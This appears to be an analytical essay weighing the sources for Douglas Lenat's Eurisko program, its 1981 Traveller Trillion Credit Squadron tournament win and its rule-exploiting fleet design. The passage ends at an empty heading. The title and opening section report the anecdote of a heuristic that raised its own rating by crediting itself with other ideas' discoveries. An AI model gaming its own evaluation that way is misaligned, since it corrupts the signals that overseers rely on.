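# Eurisko's Traveller Victories and Its Self-Crediting Heuristic: What the Evidence Supports

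## Eurisko, the tournament and the sources of the story

Eurisko was a computer program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat built and ran from 1976 until about 1984. Lenat gave it the basic concepts of a field, such as set theory or microchip design, and a set of heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. The program altered and combined those concepts in search of useful new ones, and it could alter its heuristics in the same way. Outside artificial intelligence, Eurisko is known mainly for its use in a science-fiction wargame.

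*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives the story as it is usually told, and the reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site, still follows the same outline. In this account, Lenat had never played Traveller, but in 1981 he described its rules to Eurisko and left it running at night, designing fleets of starships and fighting them against each other. Over the July 4 weekend he took the result to a national tournament in San Mateo, California, where most entrants had brought about twenty powerful warships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won so easily that opponents began surrendering within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before play, but Eurisko won again. They then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered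 and won a third time, so he stayed away. In a second anecdote, usually told with this one, a heuristic that Eurisko had invented rose to a very high rating, and Lenat found that it only added its own name to other successful ideas as their discoverer.

### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko's predecessor was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Stanford accepted as Lenat's doctoral dissertation in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, by Johnson's count, and 243 heuristics, according to Lenat's long 1983 paper, *EURISKO*.

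*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) initially defines a heuristic as knowledge "capable of suggesting plausible actions to follow or implausible ones to avoid". One of Lenat's simple examples is to take a function f of two arguments of the same kind, define a new function g(x) = f(x, x), and see what it does. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another of his heuristics is to look at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme value. Applying it to the function that lists a number's divisors soon leads to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

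AM used steps like these to go from sets to natural numbers, arithmetic and primes, and then to a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it found little more of value. Johnson reports that the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and the program began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

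Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which suited numbers badly. A successor to AM would therefore have to find new heuristics as it ran. The obvious method was to store heuristics in the same form as mathematical concepts, so that they could operate on one another, but for a long time this produced rubbish. By 1983 Lenat thought he knew why, and his explanation makes AM less impressive. He writes that AM was really modifying short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Its definition of "a set of sets", for instance, was a two-line test that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both lines gives another meaningful concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small, random-looking changes often worked. But the conditions and actions of heuristics ran to a page of code or more, and a small change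 to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3.

Lenat calls the labelled parts slots and the record that holds them a unit. Every concept in Eurisko had its own unit. He prints the one for the energy gun, a weapon in Traveller. One slot lists the classes to which the gun belongs, and another points to a separate unit with the gun's chances of hitting at each range. A slot called Worth rates how useful the gun is on a ship, from 0 to 1000. The rating began at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless.

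Slots with the prefix "My" describe the unit as a piece of data inside a program. The energy gun also has a MyWorth, which fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time on analogies between this weapon and others and got little out of them. MyCreator records the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that produced it. The energy gun's MyCreator is DLenat, and its recorded creation time is 16:19 on 4 June 1981, one month before the tournament.

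Eurisko worked in three nested loops. It selected a topic, such as number theory or games. Each topic had an agenda, a list of proposed tasks with ratings and reasons, and the program took the task at the top. Then it collected the heuristics that might help with the task and ran those that applied. After each task, it reviewed the results and the time spent, and could add new tasks to the agenda. When several heuristics applied, the program preferred the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal, so an undeserved Worth rating could seriously harm its later work.

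Since a heuristic was a unit, other heuristics could operate on it. Lenat describes a heuristic labelled H12 that had a good record, which a general rule recommended as grounds for broadening it. One of H12's conditions was a set of tests joined by AND, so Eurisko made a variant that used OR. The variant passed the quick preliminary test for relevance much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

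Lenat reported in 1982 that Eurisko had already produced over 300 heuristics about heuristics, but useful ones were scarcer. In about 500 hours of running in elementary mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts, among which Lenat counted 11 valuable new heuristics. He admitted with regret that none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

For Traveller, Lenat added 146 units by hand, covering weapons, kinds of damage, and the activity of fighting a battle. One of Eurisko's general heuristics was to look for examples of any concept that lacked them, and the battle unit had none. An example required two fleets, so the program designed them and simulated the fight, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then compared winner and loser, proposed several rules that would each have favoured the winning design, and checked these against earlier battles.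 If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules then constrained the next round of changes.

For four decades, readers had to rely on Lenat's account for nearly all of this. The papers give units and rules in enough detail for readers to understand the mechanism, but they couldn't tell from a printed unit how the whole program behaved. The program's files became available only after his death in 2023.

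### Trillion Credit Squadron

Game Designers' Workshop (GDW), of Normal, Illinois, published Traveller. The game's rulebook *High Guard* (second edition, 1980) covers the design of large starships and combat between them. The book *Trillion Credit Squadron* (TCS, 1981) turned these rules into a contest by giving each player a budget of one trillion credits for a fleet. GDW ran the national TCS tournaments at Origins, a games convention, on the July 4 weekend.

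Players designed their fleets before they arrived. For each type of ship, they made dozens of trade-offs, such as armour against agility (the ability to dodge) and weapons against fuel. They then combined the types into a fleet, which had its own rules. For example, ships able to collect and process fuel had to account for at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel tonnage. Lenat estimates about 50 parameters per ship, roughly ten values for each, and up to 100 different ships. That gives some 10<sup>50</sup> combinations for a single ship, including illegal ones. Neither a person nor a computer could search them all, which was part of the attraction for Lenat. He wanted a field that people had barely explored and that a computer could simulate completely.

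The usual story is right that the battles themselves left much less room for skill. Each side kept its ships in two lines, a battle line that exchanged fire and a reserve line behind it. Lenat calls most battles "tactically trivial" because the fleet designs had already settled them. He had an interest in thinking so, since his program designed fleets and had little to offer in tactics. But Housman (1982), who was running TCS events and had no stake in Eurisko, made the same complaint. His draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* objected that tactics were "limited to a two line formation" under tight rules, and proposed extra manoeuvres to make the battles more interesting.

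Most battles in the 1981 tournament still lasted two to four hours, according to Lenat. Housman had seen games go up to 550 rounds without a result, and others take five hours to get through three rounds. One annotator of Housman's draft mentions "statistical combat resolution", which presumably meant applying average results instead of rolling dice for hundreds of weapons. If so, players could estimate by hand how a battle would end, which makes it easier to believe that opponents did the calculations and resigned.

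The tournament was single-elimination, with six rounds. The winner's fleet was fully repaired after each battle, so a player could take heavy losses in every round and still advance, as long as the other side lost everything. Lenat described his fleet as relying on winning this way.

### Where the story comes from

Lenat wrote about the tournament as early as January 1982, in a two-page article in the newsletter of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The title, as listed in dblp's *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 79* (1982), was "Learning program helps win national fleet wargame tournament". "Helps win" is a more modest claim than many later writers have made for him. His *The Nature of Heuristics*, also of 1982, is mainly theory. The 1983 paper has the fullest account of both tournaments, and the journal received the manuscript in August 1982,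 a few weeks after the second one. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto published *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, a reassessment of both programs. Brown was a colleague whom Lenat had already thanked for comments in the 1983 paper, so his co-authorship hardly makes the reassessment an outside check.

Johnson's article of August 1984, which draws on an interview with Lenat and quotes freely from the 1983 paper, is probably the best single statement of the popular version. It also includes details missing from the paper, such as the figure of some 10,000 simulated battles, the week's notice of the 1982 rules, and the organisers' request that Lenat not return. Johnson quotes Lenat directly for the last two, so when they appear on LessWrong without a source, they repeat what Lenat told Johnson and are not independent evidence.

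K. Eric Drexler did much the same in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology that retells the tournament and quotes Lenat on it. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet* (DaMommio, Pugliese and colleagues), a collection of mailing-list messages, begins with a Traveller player who had found the story in Drexler's book and copied out the passage for the others. A post on a Traveller list can therefore look like a player's memory but repeat Lenat's account at third hand. In a 2009 article, Malcolm Gladwell again had Lenat describe the fleet, nearly thirty years after the event, and *Wired* repeated the story in a 2016 profile of Lenat.

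Most of the evidence outside this chain comes from the hobby. Lenat refers readers to Wiseman's report on the 1981 results in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society* (JTAS), GDW's magazine, for details of the victory and the complete fleet. The report is the best independent evidence of the result, since GDW ran the tournament and had no reason to flatter Lenat. It is weaker evidence of how the fleet was designed, because GDW could only repeat what Lenat told it. The rulebooks are also independent, and anyone can use them to check whether a given ship was legal or a trick would have worked. The surviving copy of Housman's draft is dated 4 February 1982 and comes from Lenat's own file area at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, yet Housman discusses the fleets that won in 1981 without naming Lenat or Eurisko.

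Players have tried to establish what happened. Pete started the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS* about 35 years after the first tournament. His four main sources were the fleet list in JTAS #10, Lenat's paper, Johnson and Gladwell, and three of the four lead back to Lenat. Pete was still asking which special rules had applied and whether the 1982 fleet was in print anywhere. The blog *Note to Self* (2025) describes the 1981 event as "drifting into the legend and folklore territory".

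The independent sources cover the game and the tournament. The only source on the program's inner workings is Lenat, in print, in interviews and now in his recovered files. He wrote the files too, but he wrote them for a machine to run, so they can provide evidence against his accounts that a retelling cannot.

| Who wrote it | When | Independent of Lenat? |
|---|---|---|
| GDW, *High Guard* (second edition) and *Trillion Credit Squadron* | 1980 and 1981 | Yes |
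| Wiseman, JTAS #10 | 1981 | Yes on the result; the fleet list is Lenat's entry |
| Lenat, SIGART Newsletter (listed by dblp) | January 1982 | No |
| Housman, draft rule changes | File dated 4 February 1982 | Yes, though the copy was among Lenat's files |
| Lenat, *The Nature of Heuristics* | 1982 | No |
| Lenat, *EURISKO* | 1983 | No |
| Lenat and Brown | 1984 | No |
| Johnson | August 1984 | No: interviews with Lenat and quotations from his paper |
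| Drexler, *Engines of Creation* | 1986 | No: quotes Lenat |
| DaMommio and colleagues, mailing-list posts | Undated, after 1986 | On the game, yes; the story comes from Drexler |
| Gladwell | 2009 | No: quotes Lenat |
| *Wired* | 2016 | No: profile of Lenat |
| Pete and others, forum thread | About 2016 | Partly: works from JTAS, Lenat, Johnson and Gladwell |
| LessWrong | Current version after August 2023 | No: retelling |
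| *Note to Self* | March 2025 | Separate author, writing 44 years later |
| Lenat's program files | Written while he worked on Eurisko; recovered in 2023 | No, but a direct record of the program |

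## The 1981 win and the title of national champion

### What GDW printed

Lenat's victory at San Mateo is the best-documented part of the story, because the game's publisher reported it the same year, on pages 38 and 39 of the tenth issue of JTAS. In June 1995, Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed Drexler's version of the story on a Traveller mailing list, in *HG Starships*. Mark Clark, who knew the issue, told the others that Lenat had won at Origins and that the magazine gave his designs and called his fleet the "most unique". He found no mention of a computer having designed the ships.

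Two other members of the list wrongly thought that JTAS had never printed the fleet. One of them owned every issue from the fourth onwards and could recall only one article on TCS designs, which didn't seem to be about Lenat. Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index* lists an unsigned piece, "Trillion Credit Squadron Winners", on the pages that Clark gave. Lenat credits the report to Loren Wiseman, who edited the magazine. The collector may have been thinking of one of Kevin Connolly's two articles on squadron design, in issues 14 and 15. If he could forget a two-page report in a magazine he owned, players' failure to remember a detail of the tournament is only weak evidence against that detail.

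Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, also worked from the fleet list in issue 10, but he does not describe the text around it. We therefore rely on Clark's reading for the claims that this text uses the phrase "most unique" and does not mention a computer. Clark was answering a question about a computer-designed fleet, so he would probably have noticed any mention of a computer.

The program still left a trace in the name of a ship class. Another member posted a copy of the winning fleet from a fan group's file. Its numbers of ships and their tonnages match what Clark took from the magazine, except for one fighter that Clark rounded from 99 tons to 100, and its total of 96 ships matches Johnson's article. In this list, and in Pete's discussion of the JTAS fleet, the 75 ships that made up most of the fleet are called the Eurisko class. A reader in 1981 would have seen the name but had no way of knowing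 what it meant.

Some players think Lenat should not have been allowed to win. One poster in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* argues that the fleet relied on drop tanks (external fuel tanks that a ship can discard) and that competent referees would have disqualified it. Another replies that the tournament rules permitted drop tanks until 1983. The referees accepted the fleet, and GDW named him the winner.

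The September 1981 issue of The Space Gamer (1981), a monthly hobby magazine from Austin, Texas, has a page on the convention, which it calls Pacific Origins. The page lists the awards presented on 3 July, including one for JTAS as the best professional magazine covering role-playing, and the new games on sale. It gives no tournament results, so Lenat's absence from it is little evidence of how his win was received. The magazine's readers were interested in the game, since the August issue of The Space Gamer (1981) lists TCS among a handful of games for which they had requested strategy articles.

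### One of three winners

By January 1982, Lenat had called the tournament "national" in the title of his newsletter article. Johnson writes that the players had gathered to pick a national champion, and that after the win Eurisko ranked first among American players and held honorary rank as an admiral in the game's navy. Drexler also says that Lenat and Eurisko emerged as national champion. The rank is grander in a *Technology Review* article, quoted by a poster at the start of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, which calls Lenat an "intergalactic admiral". The same article says he won in 1981 with agile little spacecraft, but Johnson describes most of that year's ships as slow and clumsy.

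The blog *Note to Self* has a different account of the title. It lists three national TCS competitions in 1981, each with its own winner:

| Convention | Place | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | San Mateo, California | Douglas Lenat |
| Gen Con East | Cherry Hill, New Jersey | Martin Misciagna |
| Gen Con XIV | Near Kenosha, Wisconsin | Mike Moline |

According to the blog, there was no play-off between them. The blog cites no source for any of this and appeared 44 years after the event, so the list needs support from another source.

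The most likely source is the JTAS report itself. Its title uses the plural "Winners", and "most unique" suggests a comparison with other fleets. The blog also puts quotation marks around "conventional" when describing the other two winners' fleets, which suggests that it took the word from a source. The timing fits too. A poster on a later page of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* mentions that issue 9 advertised games due out at the summer conventions of 1981, and issue 13 was the first of 1982, so issue 10 could have come out after all three events. This is an inference, but a copy of the magazine would settle it.

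The rulebook is stronger evidence that there was more than one event. A poster in *Eurisko and TCS* copied out the conditions that GDW printed in *Trillion Credit Squadron* under the heading "1981 Tournaments". They limited ships to technology level 12 on the game's scale and a squadron to 200 pilots. The squadron had to be able to make an interstellar jump of three parsecs and refuel from a gas giant, and every ship and small craft had to be capable of accelerating at 1 G or more. GDW had evidently planned from the start to use the same conditions at several tournaments.

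The two other conventions on the blog's list did take place. The information brochure from Gen Con (1981) dates Gen Con XIV to 13 to 16 August. Tome of Treasures' *Gen Con 14, University of Wisconsin-Parkside* gives the venue and mentions a Gen Con East at Cherry Hill earlier the same summer. Neither source confirms that anyone played TCS at these conventions, or who won.

If the list is right, Lenat won one of three tournaments of equal standing, and "national champion" is too strong. Gen Con had at least as good a claim as Origins to be a national event, since by its own account it had drawn players from both coasts as early as 1968. The Wisconsin tournament was also held nearly six weeks after the one in San Mateo, so nobody could have been champion of the whole series on the July 4 weekend. GDW may have given the Origins event a higher status than the others, which would justify the title,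 but the players' accounts show no sign of this. *Note to Self* argues that Lenat would have won a play-off anyway because his rivals' fleets were conventional. That is a reasonable guess, given the fleets he is said to have beaten at Origins, but no play-off took place. It is safer to say that Lenat won the TCS tournament at Origins in 1981.

### How many players

Estimates of the tournament's size vary, and the largest cannot be right as it stands. In his 2016 *Wired* profile, *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, Metz writes that "several hundred game nerds" gathered in a banquet hall with a tournament bracket on the wall, but he gives no source for the number. A single-elimination tournament halves the field in each round, so six rounds allow at most 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 players. Unless there were qualifying matches that nobody mentions, Metz's several hundred must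 include spectators or people who had come for other games.

Sixty-four entrants would have been a respectable turnout. Steve Jackson, the publisher of The Space Gamer, ran a tournament for his new game Killer at the same convention and was pleased with the attention it drew, and it had 65 entrants. In a field of 64, Lenat would have needed to beat six opponents at most, so the claim in some retellings that most of his opponents surrendered refers to no more than six people.

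### The battles and the resignations

Johnson describes only the first battle in any detail. The opponent destroyed 50 of Lenat's 96 ships (52%) in four rounds of fire and lost 19 of his own 20 (95%). Johnson calls this battle typical and says most players brought about twenty ships, which is consistent with the opponent's fleet. But he doesn't name the opponent, and nobody else seems to have recorded the match, so the numbers depend on Lenat's account.

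Johnson is also the source for the surrenders. He says that most opponents gave up after the first few minutes and that one resigned without firing a shot. This is hard to reconcile with his account of the first battle, in which the opponent fought for four rounds and was down to his last ship. If that battle was typical, most opponents can't have surrendered early. Lenat also estimated that most battles took hours. Perhaps Johnson meant only that the losses in the first battle were typical. Or a few quick resignations may have become "most" in the three years between the tournament and the interview.

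A more basic objection is that tournament players do not resign games they haven't played. These players had designed their fleets in advance and come to San Mateo to use them. A loss eliminated them, so resigning could not improve their standing, while playing on gave them a chance to win through lucky rolls or an opponent's mistake. Lenat, who by his own account had never played before, would have looked quite likely to make a mistake.

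A player could reasonably resign after the first exchange or two, because fleet design decided most battles. Once he saw how little damage his guns did to such heavy armour, he could calculate the rest of the battle instead of playing it out for another three hours. Chess players resign lost positions for much the same reasons.

This answer is weaker for the player who never fired, because he had seen no results from which to calculate. But he may have had another reason to resign. The runner-up was probably Johnson's opponent who resigned without a shot, although no source says so outright. Readers of Lenat's paper report in *Eurisko and TCS* that the runner-up had also brought a heavily armoured fleet. They say he yielded because Lenat had a nearly unhittable ship behind which damaged ships could withdraw for repairs, while he had neither a ship like it nor one that could destroy it. A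 poster in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* adds that the runner-up resigned once Lenat had explained his plan.

If it was, the resignation makes more sense. Two fleets of heavily armoured ships would have worn each other down very slowly, and only Lenat's side could repair its ships during the battle. The runner-up would still have had to believe that the referees would allow the tactic, and there is no record of what they said about it. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the winner, and the runner-up, whom no account names, has never given his side.

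The similarity of the two fleets is easier to believe than the rest, because Lenat had no obvious reason to invent a rival who weakened his case for Eurisko. He argued that the program had found designs that experienced players had missed. If one of those players had reached much the same design, presumably without a program like Eurisko, then people could find the main idea themselves, and only a handful of specialised ships set Lenat's fleet apart. Players disagree about the rival fleet, since the poster who mentions Lenat's explanation also calls the rival's ships agile. That poster seems to have been misled by the *Technology Review* version, to which he was replying, and another player corrects him on Lenat's own ships in the next message.

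### The laughter and the beginner

The claim that opponents laughed at the fleet comes from Drexler, whose book appeared five years after the tournament. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat two years before the book appeared, doesn't mention laughter. He writes only that the fleet "must have seemed bizarre" to the other players, which is his own supposition. Drexler may have heard about the laughter from Lenat, whom he quotes elsewhere in the passage. But he also says the contestants laughed in 1982, at the fleet of the previous year's winner, which makes the laughter sound like a repeated storytelling device. One of the players in Munn and colleagues looked over the ship designs and said he could see why people had laughed. That makes the detail believable, but he was reacting to Drexler's story and had not been at the tournament.

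A slightly better witness, posting on the later page of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, remembers a different reaction. The poster missed the convention but recalls a friend coming home and describing the winning fleet. The poster was struck by how simple the idea was and annoyed at not having thought of it. The memory is second-hand and was posted some four decades later, but it doesn't seem to come from Lenat. It suggests that people who had been at San Mateo talked about the fleet straight away, and that at least one experienced player found the idea obvious in hindsight.

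Lenat described his inexperience twice, in slightly different terms. In the words Drexler quotes, he says that nobody involved with Eurisko had yet played Traveller or watched others play, and that the tournament had no practice rounds. Speaking to Johnson, he was less sure that he had never watched: "I don't think I even watched anybody play it". He said he had never played by hand but had "talked to people about it" before setting the program to work. Nobody has contradicted him, but only someone close to him could check the claim. The conversations matter more than the lack of practice, because people who knew Traveller could have told Lenat which kinds of ship usually won or where the rules were weak. Neither he nor Johnson says who they were or what they told him.

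## The fleet entered in 1981

Lenat's 96 ships belonged to six classes. The table follows Munn and colleagues' copy of the winning fleet. Prices are in millions of credits (megacredits, or MCr), so the tournament budget of one trillion credits is MCr 1,000,000.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Armour | Main feature | List price each (MCr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 18 | Many small missile batteries | 13,030.385 |
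| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 11 | Tanker with seven heavy missile batteries | 17,584.104 |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 14 | One large meson gun | 22,291.175 |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 11 | One very large particle accelerator | 27,802.392 |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 18 | Agility 6, one heavy missile battery | 896.750 |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 10 | Small missile fighter | 127.945 |

The Wasps and Bees had no jump drives, so larger ships had to carry them between stars. According to the notes in the list, each Garter could carry one Wasp, and each Queller one Wasp and one Bee, which accounts for all ten small craft. The Wasp was the nearly unhittable "lifeboat" that damaged ships could withdraw behind, and the Queller was meant to destroy an opponent's lifeboats.

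### Reading the ship code

High Guard records each ship as a string of characters. The string for the Eurisko class is BA-K952563-J41100-34003-0. Each character after the opening letters rates one feature of the ship. Letters continue the count after 9, so A is 10 and B is 11, but the rules skip I and O because they look like digits. *High Guard III* (McKinney, 2008), a draft revision of the rulebook, includes the full table of values.

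| Character | Feature | In the Eurisko class |
|---|---|---|
| BA | Type | Battle, armoured |
| K | Size | 10,000 to 19,999 tons |
| 9 | Hull | Buffered planetoid |
| 5 | Jump drive | Rated for the ship without its drop tanks |
| 2 | Manoeuvre drive | 2 G |
| 5 | Power plant | 555 energy points |
| 6 | Computer | Model 6 |
| 3 | Crew | 131 people |
| J | Armour | 18 |
| 4 | Sandcasters, which throw out grains to obstruct incoming fire | One battery |
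| 1 | Meson screen | Weakest rating |
| 1 | Nuclear damper, which disarms nuclear warheads | Weakest rating |
| 0 | Force field | None |
| 0 | Repulsors | None |
| 3 | Lasers | One battery |
| 4 | Energy weapons (plasma or fusion guns) | One battery |
| 0 | Particle accelerators | None |
| 0 | Meson guns | None |
| 3 | Missiles | Many batteries |
| 0 | Fighter squadrons | None |

*Note to Self* decodes the same string but gives J as 19. The correct value is 18, which is also the highest armour rating the rules allowed this ship.

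A second line in the list gives the number of batteries, which are groups of weapons that fire together. It shows one battery each of sandcasters, lasers and energy weapons, and V batteries of missiles. V normally means 29, which would give the fleet's 75 Euriskos 2,175 missile batteries. The true number may be higher, because Lenat wrote that most of his ships had "50 or so" batteries, and McKinney's rules let a designer redefine the last few letters of the alphabet to express larger numbers.

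Players have sometimes misread the codes. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 took the K to mean a planetoid hull, until another player replied that K gives the ship's size and the 9 after it gives the hull type. The Garters and Quellers also have a K, but it is followed by a 1, which means a needle-shaped metal hull. The fleet therefore had 89 planetoids and 7 metal ships.

### How such slow ships won

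The players who discussed the list in 1995 found it baffling. Kenneth Hagler wrote that, apart from the Wasps, the ships were so clumsy that opponents "would have to try to miss them". He thought most of the weapons were feeble and asked how such a fleet could have won.

Michael Llaneza replied that missiles kill things, but he was judging the ships by the rules of Battle Rider, a different Traveller game, so his answer explains little about High Guard. Hans Rancke-Madsen gave a better answer, suspecting that the "crappy extra weapons" served as armour. He also pointed out that Hagler's experience came from a campaign whose referee had changed many of the rules, and he thought Lenat's fleet would have lost there.

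Hagler was right that the Euriskos were easy to hit, but in High Guard an attacker must also get through the target's active defences and then roll two dice for damage, where low totals do the most harm. Bill Cameron summarises the adjustments to the damage roll in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron*. A battery rated below 9 adds 6, which makes its damage milder, and nuclear missiles subtract 6. The target's armour is then added to the total, except against meson guns, which ignore it.

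For a small battery of nuclear missiles, the first two adjustments cancel out. Its damage total is between 2 and 12 against an unarmoured ship, but between 20 and 30 against a Eurisko, so its worst hit on a Eurisko is milder than its mildest on an unarmoured ship. Small laser batteries do even worse, because nothing cancels their extra 6. Lenat's many weak missile batteries could therefore hurt lightly armoured ships, while similar weapons on those ships did very little damage in return. Missiles also suited the technology level. Cameron notes that nuclear dampers were poor or absent at lower levels, and the rules put no limit on ammunition.

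The planetoid hull made this much armour possible. In McKinney's version of the rules, a builder can add armour up to the ship's technology level, which was 12 in this tournament. A buffered planetoid starts with 6 points, so it could reach 18, while a metal ship could reach only 12. However, 35% of the planetoid's interior had to remain solid rock, which reduced the usable space.

A planetoid hull was cheap, which *Note to Self* gives as its advantage, but its six free points of armour were worth more. At McKinney's prices, the rock for a Eurisko cost about MCr 8, against MCr 666 for the cheapest metal hull that can take armour. Boleyn's *Planetoid Hulls* gives a similar cost for hollowing out the rock under High Guard. The saving was only about 5% of the ship's list price. Six points of armour on a metal hull of this size would have cost about MCr 1,400, and a metal ship could not have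 had armour of 18 at any price.

Rancke-Madsen's idea about the extra weapons depends on another rule, which let a ship's owner choose which type of weapon suffered from a weapon hit. Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*, a collection of corrections to the rulebook, explains that a hit normally removes one battery. If the ship has only one battery of that type, the hit lowers that battery's rating instead. A Eurisko had one laser battery rated 3 and one energy battery rated 4. Together they could absorb seven one-point hits before the ship lost a missile battery.

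Hagler had partly guessed this when he wondered whether the energy weapons exploited a quirk in the damage rules. Lenat confirms it in his 1983 paper, writing that the single laser on most of his ships was there "just to absorb damage from enemy fire". A poster quotes the paper at length in the forum thread *What is a Safari Ship?*.

### Seventy-five ships against twenty

Armour could not protect the Euriskos from meson guns. A player called The Oz, in another thread named *Trillion Credit Squadron*, describes the design as invulnerable to everything else. Most of Lenat's opponents had about twenty ships, each built around one huge gun. Lenat says one such fleet destroyed about 15 of his ships in the first exchange of fire, so many of those guns were probably meson guns.

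Lenat defended against these guns by entering many ships. A ship could mount only one gun of this size, so twenty opposing ships could destroy at most about twenty Euriskos in a round, however powerful the guns were. Pete explains the result by Lanchester's law, a rule from military theory. Under this law, when every ship can fire at any enemy, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, but only in direct proportion to the quality of each ship.

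In the first exchange, the opponent's 20 ships destroyed 15 of Lenat's and lost 5. Lenat says his specialised ships had no need to enter the front line, so this rough calculation assumes that only the 75 Euriskos fired. Each large ship then destroyed 0.75 ships on average and each Eurisko about 0.07, which makes the large ship roughly 11 times as effective, but it had to be (75/20)<sup>2</sup>, or about 14, times as effective to break even. The calculation leaves out weapons that the missiles disabled on surviving ships, which would favour Lenat further, but his margin still looks smaller than the stories of instant surrender suggest.

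After the second exchange, the opponent had 11 ships left and Lenat had 70. The fourth exchange brought the losses that Johnson reports. Lenat calls this the most common course of Eurisko's battles in the tournament, but by his account only the first opponent could have fought to the end. The second resigned without firing, later ones resigned in the first or second round of combat, and the finalist surrendered without fighting. Johnson mentions only one player who gave up without firing, but Lenat describes two.

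Later players have doubted that the fleet would beat every kind of opponent. In the thread *CT Only: Eurisko and TCS*, one player calls it "not invincible", though good against fleets with large guns, and argues that swarms of fighters and small, fast ships were the better choice at technology level 12. Another disagrees and calculates that a single frigate with a heavy missile battery could destroy about ten fighters in some 60 rounds without taking damage. Cameron also rates fighters highly at this level, except against targets with extreme armour, such as the Euriskos. The players agree more about what would happen if two Eurisko fleets met. Missiles could never settle the battle, so it would depend on the four Cisors and their meson guns.

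### The budget

At list prices, the fleet's 96 ships cost MCr 1,226,848, which is 23% over the limit. The 75 Euriskos alone cost MCr 977,279.

The explanation is almost certainly a discount for repeated designs. In McKinney's rules, the first ship of a class costs its full price and each identical ship after it costs 80%. His draft dates from 2008, so it can't prove that the discount applied in 1981, but Traveller Wiki's collected corrections to the 1980 edition also suggest a discount. The parts of a sample 20-ton launch add up to MCr 7.80, and its price is MCr 6.24, exactly 80% of that total. Two other small craft on the page have the same discount, but a corrected battle cruiser is priced at 90% of its parts.

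The cost of a Eurisko's parts shows that the list prices do not already include the discount. By McKinney's tables, and the price for power plants that Traveller Wiki uses, the added armour costs MCr 4,329, the power plant MCr 4,995, the jump drive MCr 2,664 and the manoeuvre drive MCr 388.5. These four items come to 95% of the ship's list price before counting the bridge, computer, weapons and crew quarters.

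Taking 20% off every ship gives a total of MCr 981,479. Charging full price for the first ship in each of the six classes raises this to MCr 997,825, which is 0.2% below the limit of one trillion credits. A set of drop tanks for every large ship would add about MCr 510 and stay within the limit. This is good evidence that Lenat used the discount, because an irrelevant rule would be unlikely to bring the total so close to the limit.

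### The printed conditions

The fleet met two of GDW's conditions for 1981, the limit on pilots and the minimum acceleration of 1 G, without any special ships. *Note to Self* gives the pilot limit as 100 instead of 200, but the fleet's 96 craft would meet either limit if each needed one pilot, as the blog assumes. Every class could accelerate at 1 G or more, even with full drop tanks.

Hagler was puzzled by the Garters and asked why anyone would bring tankers to a one-off battle. Lenat included them because the rules required ships able to collect fuel to hold a tenth of the fleet's tankage. According to a player who quotes the rules in reply to collins355, only streamlined or partly streamlined ships could skim a gas giant's atmosphere. Planetoids couldn't, so Lenat needed some metal hulls.

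The Garters alone would have failed this test, because they held only about 6% of the fleet's internal tankage. The Quellers were also streamlined, and including them raises the share to 13%, or 10.7% if drop tanks count. The fleet passes either way, but only because Lenat gave the Quellers needle hulls, which left them with much less armour than the Euriskos.

Drop tanks explain why a Eurisko has a jump rating of 5 when technology level 12 allows only jump-3. In McKinney's tables, a jump-5 drive takes up 6% of a ship, which is 666 tons for the 11,100-ton Eurisko. Full drop tanks added 5,550 tons, bringing the ship to 16,650 tons, and 666 tons is exactly 4% of that, the size of a jump-3 drive. The list includes a second code for the loaded ship, K931363, in which the jump rating is 3. The tanks held enough fuel for the jump, and without them the ship was smaller and more agile.

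They also freed the space for the armour. A buffered planetoid of 11,100 tons has 7,215 tons of usable interior. The drives, the power plant and its fuel took up 3,441 tons, and the added armour took 2,886. That left 888 tons for the bridge, crew, weapons and everything else. Fuel for a three-parsec jump would have taken up at least 3,330 tons, so a Eurisko that carried it internally would have had to give up nearly all its added armour.

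The 99-ton Bee is harder to justify under the rules, because it has a planetoid hull and McKinney's revision forbids those for craft under 100 tons. He may have added this restriction in 2008. If it already applied in 1981, the referees overlooked it, but the three Bees were too few and too weak to affect the result. Hagler thought them a poor example of a fighter because they were heavily armoured and had no agility.

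### The dispute over drop tanks

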